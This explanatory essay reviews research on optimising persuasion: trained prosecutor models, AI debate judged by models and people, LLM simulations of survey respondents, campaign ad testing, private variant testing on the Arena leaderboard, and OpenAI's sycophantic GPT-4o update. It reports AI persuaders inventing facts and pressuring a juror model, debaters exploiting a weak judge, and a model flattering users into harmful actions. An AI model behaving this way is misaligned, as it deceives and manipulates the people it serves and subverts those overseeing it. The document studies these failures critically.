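A juror model started with a 10% probability of guilt. Before training, two prosecutor models of different sizes raised that probability by 49 and 37 percentage points. After 100 training steps, both raised it by 86 points, to about 96% on average. The number of invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six.

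The researchers also checked which strategies were associated with larger belief shifts, adjusting for the strength of each case. Misrepresenting evidence, pressuring the juror and inventing facts were among the most effective, but logical argument also did well. Since the reward did not distinguish between these strategies, training could favour whichever was easiest to find.

The inventions also became cruder, as models given the case record and one of the claims were better at spotting falsehoods from later in training than from earlier. The juror model was increasingly persuaded even as the lies became more obvious, so it probably has a weakness that a careful human reader may not share. The same model also counted the inventions, so the count may leave out the lies it is worst at detecting.

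The habit of inventing facts carried over to other kinds of trials, in which the models sold a house or gave nutrition advice. This transfer between subjects doesn't show that the arguments would convince a different judge.

Two studies come closer to testing that. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) trained some persuaders only on simulated receivers that weigh evidence perfectly, and others on a mixture of receivers that reason in different ways. The persuaders trained on the mixture produced larger belief changes in new cases. Elsayed and colleagues had similar success optimising pictures against ten networks at once.

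In the other study, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), language models argued over questions about a story that the judge couldn't read. The persuaders wrote up to 32 versions of each argument, and an evaluator model picked the one it rated most likely to convince a judge. Selection by one model affected the verdicts of three language-model judges. But its effect on GPT-4-Turbo was weaker when the evaluator was GPT-4-Base, a version without the later training that makes a model a helpful assistant, so even closely related models preferred different arguments.

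### Predicting the results of experiments

The second requirement is that models respond as people do. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues asked GPT-4 to play representative Americans reading the materials of 70 survey experiments. They predicted each experiment's effects by comparing the simulated answers of its treatment and control groups. Across 476 effects, the predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real results, at least as high as that of human forecasters' predictions.

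The published version, *Large language models can predict results social science experiments*, covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. GPT-4's predictions still correlated highly with the measured effects in studies that were not public when its training data ended, so it wasn't just recalling the results. It overestimated the size of effects. If it does so to a similar degree for every message, a persuader can still use it to choose between messages, because the ranking stays the same. The predicted gain will still be too high, which shows up as a transfer gap.

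The correlation of 0.85 is less useful to a persuader than it looks, because it pools effects from many different experiments. Suppose the average effects of the experiments have a standard deviation of 1.6 points, and the treatments within each experiment vary around that average with a standard deviation of 1 point. A model that knew every experiment's average and nothing about the differences within it would have a correlation of

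1.6 / √(1.6² + 1²) = 0.85

A persuader with ten messages for the same conclusion would learn nothing from that model, because ρ in the best-of-k formula would be zero. The real GPT-4 presumably has some information about the differences between the messages, but a pooled correlation can't show how much.

Megastudies, which test many treatments on the same outcome, are closer to the persuader's problem. In 15 of these, with 606 effects, the correlations were lower but still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasters. GPT-4 may therefore choose between messages about as well as a panel of experts, at a tiny fraction of the cost, but experts are not very good at this either. Hewitt's earlier work on campaign messages found no theory that reliably identified the strong ones.

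Language models simulate people more accurately when trained on human responses. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues used 2.9 million responses from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments. In studies the model had not seen, this training improved the match with the distribution of people's answers by 36%. A persuader who practises on such a model is using data on people, though the data are free.

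Critics have warned against replacing real respondents with simulated ones. A 2026 preprint, *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, concludes that simulated responses sometimes come close to human behaviour but are unreliable. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) describes sharp criticism of Binz and colleagues, who trained a language model on choices from psychology experiments and claimed that it could predict behaviour in any experiment describable in words. Part of the dispute is about what the model predicts.

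### Predicting individual people

To personalise an argument, a persuader needs a model of the individual reader. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) tested how much a language model has to know about someone to answer as they would. An AI system interviewed 1,052 American adults about their lives for roughly two hours each. The participants also filled in surveys, including the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire on politics, religion, family and trust in institutions. They answered the surveys again two weeks later. The figures below come from a 2026 revision of the study, which used Claude Opus 5.5 for the main simulations.

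| Basis of the prediction | Answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| The commonest answer, for everybody | 59.3% |
| Age, gender, race, politics and similar details | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and surveys | 72.8% |
| Interview and surveys, with a model trained on other people's answers | 75.2% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Guessing the most common answer requires no knowledge of the person, so it serves as the baseline, and people's consistency with themselves is again a rough ceiling. The gap between them is about 20 points. Demographic details close one point of that gap, and an interview plus surveys closes 13.5, or two thirds. This fits the persuasion trials, where a file with a reader's age and party added little.

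*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports a widely circulated earlier figure from this project, that agents built from interviews matched people's answers 85% as consistently as people matched their own. Giving everybody the most common answer would score about 75% on that scale (59.3 / 79.5), so 85% is less impressive than it sounds. The European study used a tougher comparison, a statistical model fitted to demographics. Its language model got the direction of differences between groups right 84.3% of the time, against 76.8% for the statistical model and 50% for guessing. On held-out questions, the language model's predicted distributions of answers were 12% closer to the real ones.

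Knowing what people already think is useful to a persuader, but it is different from knowing how an argument would change their views. In the five experiments with treatment and control groups that Park and colleagues included, the simulations exaggerated the treatment effects. Basing simulations on interviews and surveys closed about 46% of the gap between simulations based on demographics and real people, but it didn't help in games with real money, where the simulated people stayed more rational than the real ones.

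A fitted rule may work better than a description of a person. The researchers behind *Using Cognitive Models* fitted a formula by the economist David Grether to verdicts in 446 Old Bailey sessions, covering 56,623 cases:

odds of guilt after the evidence = (strength of the evidence)^α · (odds of guilt before)^β

A perfect reasoner has α = β = 1. If the prior probability of guilt is 30% and the evidence is four times as likely if the defendant is guilty as if innocent, that reasoner puts the probability of guilt at 63%. A judge who underweights evidence, with α = 0.5, puts it at 46% and would acquit where the perfect reasoner would convict. Language models given the fitted numbers matched the real verdicts better than models given a description of the judge.

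### Arguments selected on a model and read by people

Khan and colleagues also used human judges to test arguments selected by a language model. Two language models argued for opposite answers to a question about a science-fiction story. They could quote from the story, and a tool marked the genuine quotes. The debate lasted three rounds, and GPT-4-Turbo picked the most convincing of 16 versions of each argument. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, a single model argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time.

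Twenty-one people gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions. They were right 88% of the time after a debate and 78% after a consultancy. People who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time, but they answered a different set of questions.

So debate helped people, but this doesn't show that selecting more persuasive arguments did. For language-model judges, the researchers varied the selection directly. Accuracy rose with more selection in debates and fell in consultancies. For people, the evidence is weaker:

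- In preliminary rounds with GPT-4 debaters, ranging from no selection to the best of several versions, accuracy in fixed debates stayed within the same 86% to 92% as in the main test. The questions changed between rounds, so a small effect could be hidden.
- Debates between weaker models, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5, gave lower accuracy. But the underlying models and the questions had changed, and the debaters still went through selection.
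- People did about equally well with both weaker models, although language-model judges strongly preferred one of them. The difference in their ratings was 139 points, which means that Claude 2.1 would have won about 69% of debates between the two. Khan and colleagues take this as a sign that people and models differ in what persuades them.

The models had other biases that the human judges mostly lacked: they favoured longer arguments and were overconfident, and some changed their verdict when the two answers swapped places. A persuader who searches hard for arguments that convince a model will find such biases, but exploiting them will do little to persuade a person.

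### Why an opponent changes the result

Let s_T be how convincing the argument for the true answer is, and s_F the same for the false one. With f(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), a simple model of the two conditions is

accuracy in a debate = f(s_T − s_F)

accuracy in a consultancy = ½ · [f(s_T) + 1 − f(s_F)]

In a debate, anything that makes both sides equally more persuasive cancels out. The liar and the honest debater can both use a confident tone or a tidy structure, so only the difference between them counts. A consultancy has only one persuader, so there is no opposing side to cancel these effects. The invented numbers below show how the same selection can help in one setting and hurt in the other.

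| | Before selection | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the true side, s_T | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Strength of the false side, s_F | 0 | 0.8 |
| Judges who accept a false consultant | 50% | 69% |
| Accuracy in consultancies | 69% | 63% |
| Accuracy in debates | 88% | 90% |

Selection adds more to the true side than to the false side here, but the honest consultant was already convincing most judges and had little left to gain. If selection added 1 to each side, debate accuracy would stay at 88%, and if it added more to the false side, accuracy would fall. Debate therefore depends on Irving and colleagues' assumption that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

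Verified quotes probably made that assumption true in this case. The debater defending the false answer couldn't invent passages, and the opponent could quote passages that the first debater left out. When Khan and colleagues removed the quotes, language-model judges became less accurate. In consultancies, 74% of human judges' errors came from failing to get the decisive passage out of a consultant who was hiding it. In debates, 67% came from the honest debater choosing poor quotes. The researchers expect that without checkable evidence, a debater could make up a story in which the false answer is true.

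Pooling several human verdicts on each question by vote raised debate accuracy from 88% to between 95% and 98%. Voting over repeated verdicts from a language model raised its accuracy by 4 points in debates but slightly lowered it in consultancies, where a vote can confirm a mistake the verdicts share.

### Debate without quotes

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test with 507 people. The topics were little-known scientific developments, the debaters had no private text to quote, and about half the participants started with a false general belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate (p = 0.028), but was almost unchanged after a single consultant's argument (51.3% to 48.8%).

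The percentages suggest that the debate group had about 92 readers and the consultancy group about 80. With groups that small, the 9-point gap between their final scores has a standard error of nearly 8, so it could be chance. The debate group also started 10 points lower, which gave it more room to rise. Still, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also found that debate beat consultancy for people judging claims about COVID-19.

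Both studies cast doubt on simulated judges. In the COVID-19 study, language models that played people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 70.1% for real people, so a persuader who practised on them would face a tougher audience than the real one. In the study by Carro and colleagues, some models could answer most of the questions correctly before the debate. Without any assigned beliefs, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 85% before the debate and 79% after it, while GPT-5.2 went from 85% to 90%. When the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold the false belief, it scored 13% before the debate and 8% after it, which made it a poor stand-in for a mistaken person who might change their mind.

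Other experiments have found limits to debate. Carro and colleagues cite one in which training debaters against a weaker model improved that model's accuracy as a judge of mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites tests of four oversight games. In these tests, debate did best for a given gap in ability, but every method worked less often as the supervised system grew stronger.

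### Which links people have tested

| Link | Tested on people? |
|---|---|
| Practice on a model makes arguments work better on that model | Not applicable. Wei and colleagues and Khan and colleagues show it for models. |
| The arguments also work on other models | Not applicable. Khan and colleagues found partial transfer. |
| Models predict the average effect of a treatment | Yes, against real experiments, but less well for similar treatments side by side. |
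| Models predict individual answers | Yes, by Park and colleagues, for standing opinions more than for changes of mind. |
| Two opposed persuaders selected on a model leave people better informed | Yes, but without a group that read unselected arguments on the same questions. |
| One persuader selected on a model misleads people more than an unselected one | Only in part. |

For a lone persuader, the last row matters most. Wen and colleagues came closest to testing it, but they based their stand-ins for evaluators on human choices and behaviour, so their persuader wasn't practising on an ordinary language model. The Reddit experiment used an ordinary language-model judge, but no group received a randomly picked comment, so we can't tell whether the judge's choice made any difference.

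## Systems in use that learn from live audiences

Some persuaders test on the public instead of practising on a stand-in. Political campaigns show draft advertisements to survey samples, AI companies enter unreleased models in a public ranking where visitors vote, and OpenAI has trained ChatGPT partly on its users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. All three give query access to human judgment on a scale that few academic trials reach. Campaigns measure what people intend to do after seeing a message, while the AI companies mostly record which responses people like.

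### Campaigns that test their advertisements

Swayable, a US technology company, runs randomised tests of advertisements for Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns. A campaign uploads several videos about one candidate. Swayable recruits people online, shows each person one of the videos or an unrelated public service announcement, and asks how likely they are to vote for the candidate. Hewitt and colleagues obtained all 146 of these tests from the 2018 and 2020 elections, which covered 617 advertisements by 51 campaigns and had over 500,000 respondents. Three of the researchers worked for Swayable, which profits if campaigns believe in testing. But the team analysed the complete archive, so neither the company nor its clients could hold back disappointing results.

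The first two columns of numbers below come from the archive. The last column is a rough estimate, from the best-of-k formula, of how much a campaign gains by testing four advertisements and running the winner. Four is about the average number tested per experiment. The estimate assumes about 655 viewers per video, the archive's average, and a standard deviation of 20 points in their answers.

| Elections | Average effect on vote choice | Standard deviation of true effects | Estimated gain from running the best of four |
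|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, below presidential level | 2.3 pp | 1.5 pp | 1.4 pp |
| 2020, below presidential level | 1.2 pp | 0.5 pp | 0.3 pp |
| 2020, presidential | 0.8 pp | 0.3 pp | 0.1 pp |

On average, the standard deviation of the advertisements' effects was about half their mean, so an advertisement 50% better or worse than average is common. Finding the better ones requires a precise enough test. In the 2018 races, testing each video on 655 viewers was enough to capture about 90% of the possible gain. In the presidential race, where the advertisements differed much less, the same test would have captured only about a third.

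Small gains from testing are still worth paying for when millions of people see the winning advertisement. Hewitt and colleagues simulated US Senate campaigns with media budgets of $500,000 to $5 million, using an earlier estimate that television advertising costs about $200 per vote. The best plan was to spend 10% to 13% of the budget on testing if advertisements varied as much as they had measured, and nothing if advertisements hardly differed. At $200 per vote, a campaign with $5 million would win 25,000 votes without testing. If it spent 12% on tests and found an advertisement 51% better than average, the remaining $4.4 million would win about 33,200.

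Richer campaigns gain more from testing because the cost of a test doesn't depend on how many people later see the winning version. In the simulations, they paid around $50 less per vote than small campaigns. Query access therefore helps persuaders most when they have large audiences, as it does when evaluator models are poor and results transfer well between people.

The simulations assume that when voters see advertisements at home instead of in a survey, the average effect and the differences between advertisements shrink by the same proportion. Nobody has tested this with many advertisements. Hewitt and colleagues cite research suggesting that the messages that do best in surveys also tend to change behaviour most, which makes the assumption plausible. The dollar figures are much less certain than the finding that advertisements differ.

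### What one election teaches about the next

A campaign could save money if the features of winning advertisements stayed the same across elections. Research assistants rated each advertisement on features that academics or campaign staff think matter, including tone, messenger, use of facts and pushiness. Hewitt and colleagues then checked whether each feature predicted larger effects in each set of elections.

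Only one of 39 such checks gave consistent, statistically significant results. Pushier advertisements made people view the candidate more favourably in both sets of 2020 races, but this effect didn't carry over to vote choice. Features that predicted success in 2018 did not do so in comparable races in 2020. Even within one set of elections, all the main features together explained at most about a third of the variation in effects on vote choice, and sometimes none of it.

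One explanation for this result is that a message's effect depends on what else voters have recently heard. An advertisement about a candidate's record may be useful one month, after an attack on that record, and pointless the next. Noise in the ratings, which hides real patterns, is a less likely explanation. The ratings were noisy, particularly for subjective features such as pushiness, but the result was the same for features that raters agreed on.

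Results for a particular advertisement last longer than general lessons. Hewitt and colleagues re-analysed studies that had retested policy advertisements after six months, and found that advertisements that did better the first time also tended to do better the second time. So a campaign can test advertisements in spring and use the best one in autumn, but it has to test again at the next election because voters and their circumstances, unlike a fixed classifier, keep changing.

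Campaigns have responded by testing more. Swayable ran tests for Democratic candidates in 6 of the 30 closest House races in 2018 and in 20 of the 36 closest in 2022. The total share of races with testing is higher because other companies sell the same service.

### What practitioners know without testing

Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024), in *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, found that campaign professionals and members of the public were both barely better than chance at predicting which messages work. They measured the effects of 172 messages about 21 political issues, then asked 1,524 practitioners and 21,247 members of the public to predict them. Once the researchers allowed for the public's overestimates of the effects, the practitioners were not meaningfully better than the public. Practitioners with long experience or expertise on the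 issue did no better than other practitioners.

Part of this failure may come from measurement noise. The experiment collected about 390 answers per message, so each average has a standard error of about 1 point, assuming the same 20-point standard deviation. If one message is truly 1 point better than another, the experiment would rank them correctly only 76% of the time, and a perfect forecaster would appear wrong the other 24%. But noise affects both groups equally, so it is a weaker explanation for why practitioners did no better than the public.

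Some evidence points the other way. In *Politicizing mask-wearing* (2022), 1,034 people predicted how well seven messages would encourage Americans to wear masks. Academics and practitioners were more accurate than laypeople, though every group overestimated the effects. That study covered far fewer messages, and practitioners in public health may have had more feedback on their past work.

Stafford reports, in notes on an interview with Broockman (*Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*), that practitioners' predictions also disagreed with one another, so practitioners don't even share a mistaken conventional wisdom. He suspects that campaign staff judge advertisements by their own reactions, and that staff are younger and more political than the voters they need to win over.

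A practitioner who picks the better of two messages 55% of the time has a ρ of about 0.16 in the best-of-k formula. In the 2018 races, choosing among four advertisements with that accuracy would have gained about 0.2 pp, compared with 1.4 pp from a test. Human persuaders' own knowledge of their audience is therefore a poor substitute for query access, but many still rely on it. Only 53% of the practitioners in the study by Broockman and colleagues said they often used rigorous testing, according to *How Well Do Political Practitioners Actually Persuade the Public?* by Grow Progress, which sells message testing.

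Campaigns that test their advertisements do not necessarily mislead voters. The test records only how viewers intend to vote, whether the advertisement is true or false. The research assistants did not rate the advertisements for accuracy, so the archive can't show whether testing favours misleading claims.

### Private tests on a public chatbot ranking

AI companies have a comparable testing ground in Arena, a chatbot-voting website formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), the site chooses the two models whose answers a visitor compares, and reveals their names only after the visitor has voted for one answer, a tie or both being bad. It turns the votes into Bradley–Terry scores, on a scale where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of votes.

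*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examines how companies used Arena before releasing their models. Arena let developers enter several unreleased versions of a model under disguised names, see how visitors voted, and publish only the version they chose. The researchers collected about 5,800 comparisons between January and March 2025 and traced the disguised models to their developers. They found 10 from Google, none from academic laboratories, and 27 from Meta, all in the month before it released Llama 4. Including Arena's separate ranking for image questions, Meta had 43.

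Developers also received visitors' questions, which are useful training data. OpenAI and Google received an estimated 20.4% and 19.2% of all the data, while 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, together received 29.7%. Developers can get more data by entering more variants. When the researchers entered three models of their own instead of one, their share of the site's questions rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

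As they disclosed, several of the researchers worked for Cohere, an AI company that competes in Arena's ranking and had complained to Arena that its model was shown too rarely. Their counts are still the best available, but they are probably too low because they cover only three months.

### How much the private tests gained

The size of the advantage is in dispute. Singh and colleagues simulated a developer who enters many variants and publishes the best score. One passage of their paper gives a gain of about 100 points for 10 variants, and another gives about 50 points for 20 variants. Both figures can't be right for the same simulation, because the best of 20 variants should score at least as high on average as the best of 10.

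They also ran small real tests, in which two identical copies of one model scored 1,052 and 1,069, a difference well within the margin of error. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine other models ranked between them.

Arena replied that the simulated gain came from the researchers' arbitrary choice of spread between variants. Its own analysis put the advantage at about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes each, falling towards zero as new votes came in. Arena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that the simulation mixes variants that score highest through luck with those that voters really prefer. The note considers only luck a distortion, since helping developers find their best model is part of a ranking's job.

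The figure of 11 points is a plausible estimate of the effect of luck. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a model's score has a standard error of about 6.3 points. The luckiest of 50 identical models would score about 14 points above average, or 2.25 standard errors.

But a persuader benefits from the part of the gain that is real. Suppose that the true scores of 27 variants have a standard deviation of 15 points. The variant with the best test result would be published with a score about 33 points above average. About 5 of those points would be luck, which later votes would remove. The other 28 would be real, enough for the variant to win 54% of votes against an average one. The developer would have made its model more appealing to voters by testing on them, without necessarily making it more accurate.

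Direct comparisons between variants may be especially informative. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* analyzes 1.8 million Arena votes and finds that those between versions of one model are 1.37 times as decisive as the models' scores predict. The paper's explanation is that people compare near-copies on the few details where they differ. A developer that compares its variants directly will therefore see small differences clearly, but may overestimate how much they matter against a competitor's model.

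Arena's first public answer was that it publishes only the score of the model a company releases. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, objected that this doesn't address companies choosing the best of dozens of unpublished scores. The answer is also hard to reconcile with the case of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which reached second place in April 2025 while users wondered why the model they could use seemed worse. According to the press report *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, Meta may have entered a slightly different version, "optimized for conversationality".

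### What the votes reward

Singh and colleagues also tested what a developer gains by training on Arena data. They gave a language model a fixed amount of further training and raised the share of Arena data in it from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, while other tasks improved little. Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and is scored by a language model instead of human votes. This is a fair objection to the claim that Arena data raise a model's score with people, because the experiment measured only its score with a language-model judge. To extend the result to human votes, the researchers rely on a reported correlation of 98.6% between ArenaHard and Arena. A correlation that high across ordinary models may not hold for models trained specifically on Arena data.

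There is better evidence that voters respond to superficial features. *RSI Arena* (2026) reports that people prefer longer and more formatted answers, and that Arena has adjusted its scores for this by default since May 2025. The adjustment estimates how much length, headings, lists and bold text each affect votes, and removes those effects from the scores. This makes these crude cues much less useful for climbing the ranking. The adjustment doesn't correct for a confident tone or flattery. It also leaves the votes themselves unchanged, so a model trained on them still learns to write long answers.

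Surge AI, a company that supplies human ratings to AI developers, checked 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one of its examples, voters preferred an answer with an invented detail about *The Wizard of Oz*. The company has a commercial interest in showing that volunteers judge badly, and its reviewers' verdicts are opinions too unless the question has a checkable answer. The 52% therefore can't be used as the rate at which voters accept false claims, though the *Wizard of Oz* vote is a clear example of that error.

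*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes that preference rankings measure how persuasive a model's answers are to typical users. This conclusion is too strong, because votes record whether users approve of an answer, not whether it changed their beliefs, and many users probably like an answer because it is right.

After the dispute, Arena promised to state explicitly that any developer may test several variants. It also promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, the new model's score would be marked as provisional until it had 2,000 fresh votes. LMArena's September 2025 policy limits the ranking to generally available models and adds a public log of changes to the method. The provisional label addresses scores inflated by luck, but developers can still keep whichever variant voters like most.

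### An update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes, in unusual detail for a company, how training on users' approval went wrong.

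OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT, changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and brought in fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also believes user feedback probably made the problem worse, because users can favour agreeable answers.

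An invented example shows how a signal can do little harm at one weight and a lot at another. Take the person who believes that a supplement cures colds. The main signal scores the blunt, correct reply 1.0 and the warm, agreeable one 0.4. The user-feedback signal scores them 0.4 and 1.2. If user feedback has weight w and the main signal 1 − w, then

warm score − blunt score = 1.4w − 0.6

so the warm reply wins once w exceeds 43%. Suppose the model starts out twice as likely to give the blunt reply. By the training formula given earlier, with β = 5, the warm reply's share of the two is 17% when w is 30%, and 62% when w is 60%. A few changes that each shift the balance slightly could therefore cross the threshold together, even if none does so alone.

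Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran its standard test sets, which generally gave good results. It also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users received the new model while others kept the old one, and compared clicks, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Users seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no test for sycophancy, and the company released the update because of the good user results. It later called this "the wrong call".

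The A/B test failed because it measured nearly the same thing as the new training signal. A model trained towards what users click on will do well on a test that counts clicks. Approval showed no sign of a transfer gap, since the model had learned to please people and did please them. The damage was in effects that clicks don't record, such as a user acting on bad advice they had enjoyed reading.

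OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, it had found a problem through early use and user feedback that the small test had missed, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then said it would:

- treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good
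- add tests for sycophancy to its release process
- give more weight to expert testers' impressions
- let some users try models early and comment on them directly.

These changes add other measures alongside approval, which is the right remedy. The published list doesn't include dropping thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from training, and OpenAI describes that data as often useful.

The case is good evidence that training on approval can produce a model that pleases people in ways that harm them, but weaker evidence about the role of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in particular. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It did not publish a comparison of the model trained with and without those ratings, or a measure of how many false claims users accepted because of the model's behavior.

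### Many people, few rounds

None of these cases allows a clean comparison between query access and other kinds of access. Arena's largest users also had more money, more researchers and more approval data from elsewhere, so their high scores could have many causes, and Singh and colleagues accept that the models' real ability is an important one. OpenAI used two kinds of access together. It used clicks in a training signal that works like a substitute for the user, and it ran live tests on the users themselves. Campaigns come closest, because practitioners' guesses show what persuaders can do without testing, but those guesses concerned different messages from the ones in Swayable's archive.

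These persuaders also reached enormous numbers of people but had few chances to revise a message after seeing the response. Swayable's clients typically tested four finished advertisements and chose one, whereas the query attacks on image classifiers kept adjusting the same picture. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, though it tested many smaller changes in between. A service that adjusted its answers after every conversation would have far more chances to revise.
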